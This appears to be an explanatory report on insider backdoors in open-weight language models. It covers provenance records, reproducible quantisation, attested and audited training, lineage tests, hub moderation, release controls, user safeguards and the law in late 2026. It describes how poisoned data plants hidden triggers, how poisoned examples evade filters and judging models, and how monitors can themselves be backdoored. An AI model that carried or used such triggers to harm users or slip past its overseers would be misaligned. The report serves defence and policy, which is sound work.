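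An AI bill of materials is a fuller inventory that covers a model's components, training datasets, base models and dependencies, according to ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the signing project's page. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) showed how a company could use one by having a server cluster read the bill before running a model. The cluster refused a properly signed model because of its licence. A similar rule could block every model whose bill lists a base with a known backdoor. But a dishonest fine-tuner can leave the base or a dataset off the bill, and the bill's signature would still be valid.

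Publishing the training data and code lets outsiders look for poisoned examples, but a publisher can remove those examples first, and publishing the data does not prove that the weights were trained on it.

Records are harder to falsify when several people or systems create them. In-toto, a framework for creating such records, lets a project list the steps in making a release and who may perform each one. Every step produces a signed record of the hashes of its inputs and outputs. Nesbitt argues that this would have exposed Jia Tan's sabotage of xz, because the release archive contained files that were missing from the public source code. It would not have exposed Miller or Link, who published their changes in the normal way. For models, a similar rule could require the published weights to have the same hash as the weights produced by training.

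### Repeating the conversion

A signature on a model's original weights does not verify a GGUF file quantised from them, because quantising changes the weights. The converter could sign the new file, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file. The user could instead have someone repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare the hashes of the two files.

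Repeating a model's conversion to GGUF exactly is rarely straightforward at present. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, and all lacked details of the software build used, such as the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. GGUF has no standard field for these details, so the omission is due partly to the format and partly to publishers' habits. By the looser of two definitions, the original weights and other inputs were available for 148 of the repositories.

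The build matters because it can affect how a program rounds numbers. A program that calculates a × b + c may round once at the end, or once after multiplying and again after adding. The small difference in the result can change the scale the converter chooses for a group of weights, and therefore the stored values.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. The published descriptions were enough to reproduce only one. When the researchers also supplied the precision used for each part of the model and the right arithmetic setting, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on a standard PC processor. The setting that made different machines agree had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model they checked.

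A tester could accept small differences instead of demanding an exact match, but a saboteur could then hide changes among them. Random changes to up to about 0.2 per cent of weights were indistinguishable from honest variation, and the researchers' statistical test did not detect a targeted edit. An exact repeat of the conversion would expose a converter who altered the weights, but not a backdoor already present in the original, including one designed to appear only after quantisation.

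Most of the original models are public, so repeating a conversion reveals little new, and quantisation runs on an ordinary processor. Because so many people use converters' copies, recording the build seems worth the small effort to remove one opportunity for sabotage.

### Attested training

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that this environment can prove to someone elsewhere which program it is running, identified by the program's hash, a process called attestation. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends attestation to generative models, recording hashes of the datasets and properties of the training.

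If the record covers the program, the data and the finished weights, attestation would catch an insider who secretly swapped the dataset or edited the weights after training, but not one who chose a poisoned dataset from the start, because the attestation that training used that dataset would be accurate. The company can keep its data private because outsiders need to see only the hashes, but outsiders then have to trust someone else to inspect the data.

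Training a large model entirely inside a processor's isolated area is often too slow, because large models need graphics processors. Newer hardware reduces this problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that extends the protection to NVIDIA's graphics processors and encrypts the connections between them. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider instead trains at full speed on ordinary hardware while committing to hashes of the intermediate states. A protected processor later checks these by repeating parts of the training.

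The insider may also own the machine. *PAL\*M* cites TEE.fail, an attack that broke these protections by intercepting the connection between a processor and its memory. A cloud company can keep most of its staff away from the hardware, but a fine-tuner working at home cannot offer that assurance.

### Checking a sample of the training

A client who pays another company to fine-tune a model could repeat some of the steps and compare the results. In Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, the provider records a hash at every training step and saves complete copies of the training state at intervals. It then seals the whole record before learning which steps the auditor will check. If N is the number of steps, k the number the provider altered and s the number the auditor chooses at random, the chance of choosing at least one altered step is

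1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the chance is 5 per cent if the provider altered one step, 23 per cent for five and 41 per cent for ten. To have a 95 per cent chance of choosing one of five altered steps, the auditor would need to check 90. The chance of detection can be higher than this because the auditor often has to repeat earlier steps to reach the chosen one.

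Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the work of an audit by focusing on training steps where the model's error or weights had changed unusually. This cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38 per cent when the provider had skipped steps. They decided how many checks each method needed by using the locations of the altered steps, which a real auditor would not know.

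The method would suit a client who supplies the data and worries that the provider will add something to it. The auditor has to see the model, the saved states and the batches of data. The method does not cover poison in the agreed data, so it offers no protection if the insider works for the client and prepared that data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, a type of mathematical proof, to show that training followed agreed rules. This would reveal less about the data and model, but the proofs take extra computing to generate.

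### Repeating all of it

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, go further by making every training step of a 1.6-billion-parameter model repeatable, bit for bit, on different kinds of computer. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals because each addition involves rounding. Over a long training run, these differences produce different weights. To prevent this, the team fixed the order of every sum, the random numbers and the sequence of the training data.

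The release includes the data, code and saved states, along with a program for checking any training step on an ordinary computer. One person could not repeat the whole run, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. If every step matches, the published data and procedure produced the published weights, so nobody could have added secret training examples or edited the weights afterwards.

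A training record that outsiders can rerun in full would catch more insiders than any other record described here. Checking the full run matters for backdoors because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant one, and checking only a sample could easily miss them. An insider could still put those documents into the public dataset, where outsiders would have to find them among a vast amount of ordinary text. The core training operations also run several times slower than usual, and the developer has to reveal everything it trained on. A publicly funded project could accept those conditions, but a company that fine-tunes on customers' private records could not.

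| Record | Insider it would catch | Main cost | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared base model | None by itself | Almost nothing | The base model's name |
| AI bill of materials | None who falsifies it | Keeping the list up to date | Names of datasets and components |
| Published data and code | One who leaves the planted examples in | Legal and privacy checks | All the data |
| Repeatable conversion | A converter who changes the weights | One more conversion | Little, if the original is public |
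| Attested training | One who departs from the attested program or data | Special hardware, often slower training | Mainly hashes |
| Sampled repeats | A hired fine-tuner who departs from the agreed training, with some probability | Repeating part of the training | Model and data, to the auditor |
| Fully repeatable training | One who departs from the published data or procedure | Much slower core operations | Everything, to the public |

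### Testing whether one model comes from another

If a publisher hides or misstates a model's parent, researchers can often identify the parent by comparing weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model remains much closer to its base than to an unrelated model.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared seven tests on models with known ancestry. On 52 pairs of very small networks, four of the weight-comparison tests separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. One of the four did much worse on small language models, with an AUC of 0.73. A perfect result on toy networks is therefore a poor guide to performance on real ones.

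Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, checks a model's declared parent against a sample of the weights. They report an AUC of 1.0 and no false positives on models generated for testing. They also assembled a more realistic test set of 13 known descendants and 107 pairs of unrelated models, many of them chosen to be hard to distinguish. They took the correct answers from the publishers' own documentation, because Hugging Face's parent field is what the tool is meant to check. Even if the tool identified all 13 descendants, it could still miss about one in five descendants in wider use. By design, it gives no verdict on quantised copies, the form in which many people run models.

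Tests that use only a model's outputs can work on models behind a paid service, but they are less accurate. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86, which means an unrelated pair of models would look more alike than a related pair about one time in seven. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a suspect model with possible parents and with unrelated control models to test whether it resembles a possible parent too closely for chance to explain, and corrects for the number of parents tried.

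These tests would be most useful after somebody finds a backdoor in a popular base model, when a hub needs to warn the makers of fine-tunes that do not name that model as their base. As with a backdoor scan, a 1 per cent false positive rate could produce hundreds of false matches among the more popular models alone. That is manageable if the hub only sends warnings, but far too many if it removes every match. Knowing the true base also helps anyone using a scanner, such as Khilar's, that compares a fine-tune with its base.

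A close relationship between two models does not show that the backdoor survived fine-tuning. Nor does a negative result rule out inheritance, because a developer can train a new model on another model's answers without copying any weights. *Training Leaves Traces* correctly counts such models as unrelated in weights, but they may still learn behaviour from the model that produced the answers, as the smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers apparently did.

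### Whether signing is worth its cost

Nesbitt argues that a pinned hash shows only that a file has not changed since the user pinned it, not whether it was the right file then. Nesbitt is responding to a common objection to signing, that signatures seem to add little because registries already hash their files and users can already pin a version.

The objection is stronger against an insider, because a signature does not show that the model was safe when it was signed. CoSAI acknowledges that signing guarantees neither performance nor robustness, and tells producers to test their models as well. The description of OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* says users can check claims themselves "rather than having to just trust the model trainer". They can check whether the files have changed, but they still have to trust the trainer about what the model will do in Belarus. A "Signed" badge could make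 some of them less cautious.

Supporters answer that signatures let investigators identify an insider and trace a bad release. The best evidence comes from Ultralytics, a Python package that attackers compromised in December 2024. The first malicious versions carried valid attestations, which are signed records of where a release came from, because the attackers had corrupted the project's real publishing process. A later batch, uploaded with a stolen access key, had no attestations. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that this difference let investigators tell the two attacks apart. The records prevented neither attack, but they led investigators to the corrupted build system. Since November 2026, the main Python registry has also warned users when a package's provenance changes or disappears (PyPI, 2026).

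A signed model would help investigators in similar ways. If a publisher replaced a backdoored model with a clean one and denied releasing the original, a victim who had kept the files and signature could prove which weights the publisher's identity had signed. The publisher could claim somebody had stolen its account, but a log entry from its usual publishing system would make that harder to believe. The hashes would also identify exact copies on other hubs. Fine-tunes and quantised versions have different hashes, so tracing them requires the linked signatures of CoSAI's middle level or a lineage test.

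Identification deters some insiders more than others, depending on who is behind the identity. An employee who signs a company's release risks losing a job and possibly going to prison, as Davis Lu did when he sabotaged his employer's network. Jia Tan worked under a name that nobody has traced to a person, and anyone can open a new account before publishing a fine-tune. Signing takes an established company so little effort that it is worthwhile even if it only shortens an investigation. A signature from an unknown account shows that the account published the files, which gives a user little reason to trust the model.

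## What hubs, publishers and users can require of each other

A signature may identify whoever released a backdoored model, but somebody still has to take the model down, warn its users and limit the harm in the meantime. Hubs, publishers and users can each do part of this, though many of the measures below are only proposals.

### Hub rules and scanners

Hugging Face can remove a backdoored model under the general rules in its *Terms of Service* (2022), which prohibit misleading or unlawful content and let the company remove anything at its own discretion. For example, a publisher misleads people by presenting a model as an ordinary tax assistant while hiding what it does to users in Belarus.

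Hugging Face's content policy deals more directly with attacks on computers. *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, from ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms, reproduces a ban on content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model trained to delete files or write malware would break this rule. Bad medical advice does not damage systems, so to act against a model that gives it, Hugging Face would have to rely on the rule against misleading content, or on a clause that, according to ConductAtlas, lets it moderate material outside its listed categories. In 2022 it disabled access to GPT-4chan because of what the model wrote. A YouTuber had trained the model on posts from a forum notorious for racist abuse.

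Hugging Face must first learn that a backdoor exists, and its scanners don't check for learned behaviour. Hugging Face explains that the scanner from the security company JFrog parses any code it finds inside a model file. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-checking service that works with the hub, looks for risky patterns and unsafe ways of loading files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes the "backdoor" category in one scanning company's database as covering hidden changes to a model's architecture, the sequence of operations it performs. A trigger trained into the weights leaves that sequence unchanged, so it falls outside the category.

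When a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns visitors to the repository and advises the owner to remove the file. Once the file is removed, the repository appears as safe again. This works well if the owner is honest, but an insider could remove the file and leave people who had already downloaded it with no sign that anything had been wrong.

npm, the JavaScript package registry, now scans each new version before anyone can install it, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). Publishers whose packages it blocks may be able to appeal. A model hub could similarly hold back new versions of its most popular models for a few hours while it ran a backdoor scanner on the weights. This would miss many backdoors, but it would apply the scanner where a false alarm is worth investigating.

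### Takedown and warnings

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a repository, and the report opens a public discussion. Visitors can then see the accusation, but so can the publisher, who can block the accuser from interacting with the publisher's repositories. A public report that includes the backdoor's trigger also reveals it to anyone who wants to misuse it. A private channel for reporting suspected backdoors would avoid both problems.

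Hugging Face has several options short of removing a model that users flag as high risk. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists making the model less visible, asking the publisher to restrict who can download it, asking the publisher to make it private, and disabling access. Restricting downloads also creates a list of people to warn, because users must log in and share their contact details.

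None of these measures affects existing copies of a model. Anyone who makes a repository public on Hugging Face grants other users a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy and modify its contents, and the company does not delete other users' copies when the original account closes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that nobody can recall every copy of a published model, although removing it from the main hubs keeps it from many casual users.

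Removing a converter's account can have a larger effect than removing an original model. Triangle104, one of the three accounts behind half the compressed copies of uncensored models, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs counted 936 such copies there. But one hub's decision does not bind another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, its users organised to copy them to Hugging Face. Few people would do this for a model they knew was backdoored.

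Warnings about a model also do not carry over to work that other people build on it. Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of these named in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects. Flagged models had 419 declared fine-tunes, only 43 of which were flagged. One popular text classifier had 24 fine-tunes, but only four had switched to a safer file format, and the scanners had not examined most of the 24.

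A flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The one that appeared most often in GitHub code was a test file from Hugging Face. Some of the unflagged fine-tunes may also be safe. But the study shows that a warning on the original model's page does little to protect someone who uses a model derived from it.

Package registries handle this better. After confirming a report of malware, npm removes the package. When a package does not qualify for removal by its owner, npm recommends deprecating it, which leaves it available but displays a warning at every download. The npm program can also compare a project's dependencies with published security advisories, so a developer who installed a bad version months ago can still learn about the problem.

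A model hub could publish similar advisories that list the hashes of bad files, and programs that load models could check files against those lists. These checks would warn people who pin a revision and never visit the model's page. The hub could send a weaker warning to the owners of known descendants, since the backdoor may not have survived in their models.

### Release controls at the publisher

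Companies rarely publish details of how they guard against their own staff, so most of what is known about release controls comes from proposals. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that more than one person approve each release, that someone independent check that the released model is the approved one, and that the company keep a log of who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it should behave.

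At the firm that makes the tax model, one employee could look after the data, another run the training and a third publish the result. If the third employee checked the weights against the hash in the training log, nobody could substitute a backdoored copy just before release. But the person approving the release can't read the weights, and a second approval based only on test scores adds little, so they also need to check the records of the data and training.

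Banerjee and Aarne suggest that companies store training data where nobody can overwrite it, require several people to approve any change, and log every filter they apply. They also suggest adding known bad examples to test whether the filters still catch them, because an insider could sabotage the filters instead of the data.

By one calculation, filters alone are not enough. In one experiment, 250 poisoned documents averaging about 1,150 tokens each, or some 287,000 tokens in total, planted a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, an attacker has to insert a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.0003 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that very large models need no more poison than the small ones in the experiment.

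Some poisoned examples also look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a judging model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* recommends data monitoring as a primary defence, but its own poisoned conversations were openly alarming. A complete record of the data is still useful when filters fail, because investigators can search it again once they know what the model did.

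In a research note from January 2026, Forethought describes three levels of protection. Under Plan A, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and audits the finished model. Plan B omits the record, and Plan C is only the audit. The note's author suspected that the leading companies were at Plan C. If so, an insider could replace an audited model with a backdoored one without poisoning any data. This was an outsider's guess, and it concerned companies with far more security staff than most publishers on Hugging Face.

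Release controls work best against junior and mid-level employees acting alone. According to Banerjee and Aarne, senior leaders can often override security controls, have plausible reasons for unusual access, and may influence the review meant to catch them. One of their examples is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen hid this conditional behaviour from regulators, and separating roles within the company did not prevent it.

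*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends strict access rules for executives as well as other staff. Such rules need someone with the power to refuse an executive, such as a board member or an outside auditor. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests monitoring what staff ask of AI research assistants, since an insider who used one to plant a loyalty would have to explain the task in fairly plain language. Neither measure would stop an executive who also controlled the monitoring, or a group of colleagues who approved each other's work. A person who publishes fine-tunes alone has no colleague to give a second approval.

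### Disclosing triggers planted for other reasons

Publishers sometimes plant triggers for legitimate reasons. Researchers plant them to test detectors. A company may train its model to answer a secret question in an unusual way, as a fingerprint for recognising unauthorised copies later. Triggers can also control access, so that a model reveals certain knowledge only to users who supply a credential.

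Such features are technically backdoors until the publisher discloses them, and some researchers call them "positive backdoors". In *Retire the "Positive Backdoor" Label*, Li and Kim (2026) propose the more neutral term "secret alignment". They argue that people should treat such mechanisms as insecure until the developers have tested them rigorously, including for harmlessness and robustness. For example, a fingerprint that was sometimes triggered in ordinary conversation would be a defect whatever its purpose.

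Publishers of research models can easily disclose their triggers in full, as Gaperon's makers did. Full disclosure would ruin a fingerprint, because a thief who knew the secret question could train the model to answer it normally. The publisher could instead disclose that a fingerprint exists and what the response looks like, and publish a hash of the question combined with a long random number. If a tester later found the trigger, the publisher could reveal the question and the number to prove that it was the disclosed fingerprint. The random number prevents anyone from finding the question by hashing likely guesses.

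npm's new rules offer a model for where to put such a notice. Packages with legitimate functions that resemble malware now have a field in which to declare them, according to GitHub. If model descriptions had a similar field for planted triggers, hubs could make it a condition of publication. A dishonest publisher would leave it empty, but an omission would then break a specific rule, and the hub could remove the model without having to establish a motive.

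### What users can do for themselves

Many developers take no precautions when they load a model. Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no recurring pattern of checking where the model came from. Some developers had also turned on an option that lets a repository run its own code.

A user can start by reviewing one exact revision, pinning it and keeping a private copy with its hashes. The copy remains as evidence if the publisher deletes the original. A pinned model doesn't receive improvements automatically, so the user should review each new version before adopting it.

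The user should test the system as it will run, including the quantised file, chat template, system prompt and tools. If the application passes customers' countries to the model, the tests should include the countries where those customers live. A test on the publisher's demonstration page could miss a country trigger because the page doesn't pass a country to the model.

A second model can check the first one's work. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that this works for secret loyalties because one attacker is unlikely to have compromised several companies. If both models are open, they must come from different families, since two fine-tunes of the same base could have inherited the same backdoor. An automated monitor needs the same care because it can be backdoored too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were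 enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

Limits on what an agent may do are useful even if nobody ever finds the trigger. Let q be the share of requests that meet the condition, s the attack success rate and D the damage from one payload. The expected damage per request is

q × s × D

A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure q or s, but can reduce D. Suppose a firm lets its payment agent pay only approved suppliers, up to €500 a day in total. Even if every request set off the backdoor, the firm could lose at most that much a day, and the money would go to suppliers it knows.

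Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce such a limit. If the model controls which payments need approval, a backdoor can make it skip approval for all of them. A person who approves payments should see the recipient and amount from the payment request, because the model's summary could be false.

Permissions do much less about payloads that consist of text.

| Payload | Effect of limiting permissions | Other precautions |
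|---|---|---|
| Deletes files | Prevents it, if the agent cannot delete or overwrite them | Backups |
| Transfers money | Caps the loss | Approval by a person |
| Emails private data | Prevents it for blocked recipients and files the agent can't read | Monitoring of outgoing messages |
| Writes insecure code | Little, once someone runs the code elsewhere | Independent code review |
| Gives subtly bad advice | None | Expert checks, a second model |
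| Gives one group worse service | None | Comparing results between groups |

Strong monitoring can restrict a disloyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, but the effects of those actions can still add up. Slightly bad financial advice may matter little to one person but could do serious harm if 100,000 people receive it.

Good records are the main way to find this kind of failure after release. They should contain everything needed to reproduce an answer, including any tool results and the sampling settings, and any details that might trigger the failure, such as country, language and date.

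Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 come from Belarus. The model normally gives a bad answer 1 per cent of the time, but a backdoor raises this to 20 per cent for Belarus. The service then gives about 119 bad answers a day instead of 100, and a total that high would occur by chance about one day in thirty. The requests from Belarus alone produce about 20 bad answers instead of one, which is far too many to be chance. The operator can make this comparison only if its records include the country and somebody has identified the bad answers, such as through complaints or by checking a random sample. These records contain personal information, so the operator should limit who can see them and how long it keeps them.

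### The law in December 2026

Computer-misuse law fits some payloads much better than others. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, information or a command and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. A jury convicted Davis Lu of intentionally damaging his employer's computers, and a model trained to delete files would do similar damage. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested the Act against an employee who corrupts a model through access the employer granted. They think the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved.

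Bad medical advice does not damage a computer, so a prosecutor would need a different charge, such as fraud, or the victim would have to sue. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies when a person does something they know is unauthorised and either intends to impair a computer or the reliability of its data, or is reckless about doing so. Prosecutors would have to prove intent to cause damage under the US provision and at least recklessness under the UK one. Either is difficult to prove when the only evidence is a model's behaviour.

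Licences usually disclaim responsibility for accidents. Apache 2.0, which many open models use, offers no warranty and excludes most liability, except where the law requires otherwise, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. People download content from Hugging Face at their own risk, and the company limits its liability for free services to $50, except in cases such as fraud or wilful misconduct. These terms therefore give much more protection to a converter who unknowingly passes on a backdoor than to the person who planted it. German law does not let anyone exclude liability for intentional harm in advance.

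The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and manufacturers cannot contract out of it. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product can be liable if that software makes the product defective and injures somebody.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Publishers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption does not cover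 models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them adversarially, report serious incidents and keep them secure. None of these duties specifically requires providers to look for hidden triggers or disclose them.

Most fine-tuners have no such duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The firm that trained the tax model on a few thousand examples would be far below that. The Act also bans AI systems, including open-source ones, that use deliberately deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. This might cover a model that secretly pushes one group of users towards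 harmful choices, though a court would have to decide.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements that companies supply commercially. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also design their products securely and take due care over third-party components, including free ones. A volunteer who publishes a fine-tune without a commercial purpose has no duties under the Act. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines. A hub does not become a distributor merely by hosting files. The Act defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether weights published on their own count, but a commercial product that contains a model is covered.

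Hubs have a separate duty under the EU's Digital Services Act. A hosting service is generally not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but once it knows, it must act promptly to keep this protection. A hub that ignores a convincing report of an illegal backdoor could therefore lose the protection.

### The burden on small publishers

Heavier duties would be hardest on volunteers. A student who publishes a fine-tune has no second person to approve it and no money for an audit. Large companies already employ security staff and lawyers, so strict rules could leave them with even more of the market. A single insider could then do more damage, because more people would depend on each remaining publisher.

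Defenders can reply that these duties need not apply equally to everyone. Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to the most advanced models, partly to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs. A hub could also base duties on how often a model is downloaded. If it required extra checks only for models with more than 100 downloads, about 97 per cent of those on Hugging Face would be exempt. The Cyber Resilience Act puts most of the work on companies that sell products and so have the income to pay for it.

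Exemptions leave a gap, because an unknown account can publish a backdoored fine-tune that stays below every threshold until it becomes popular. Hubs could reasonably require every publisher to name the base model and declare any planted trigger, since this takes only a few minutes. More demanding checks, such as a backdoor scan or a second approver, could begin when a model becomes popular, and the hub could run the scan for publishers who cannot afford one.
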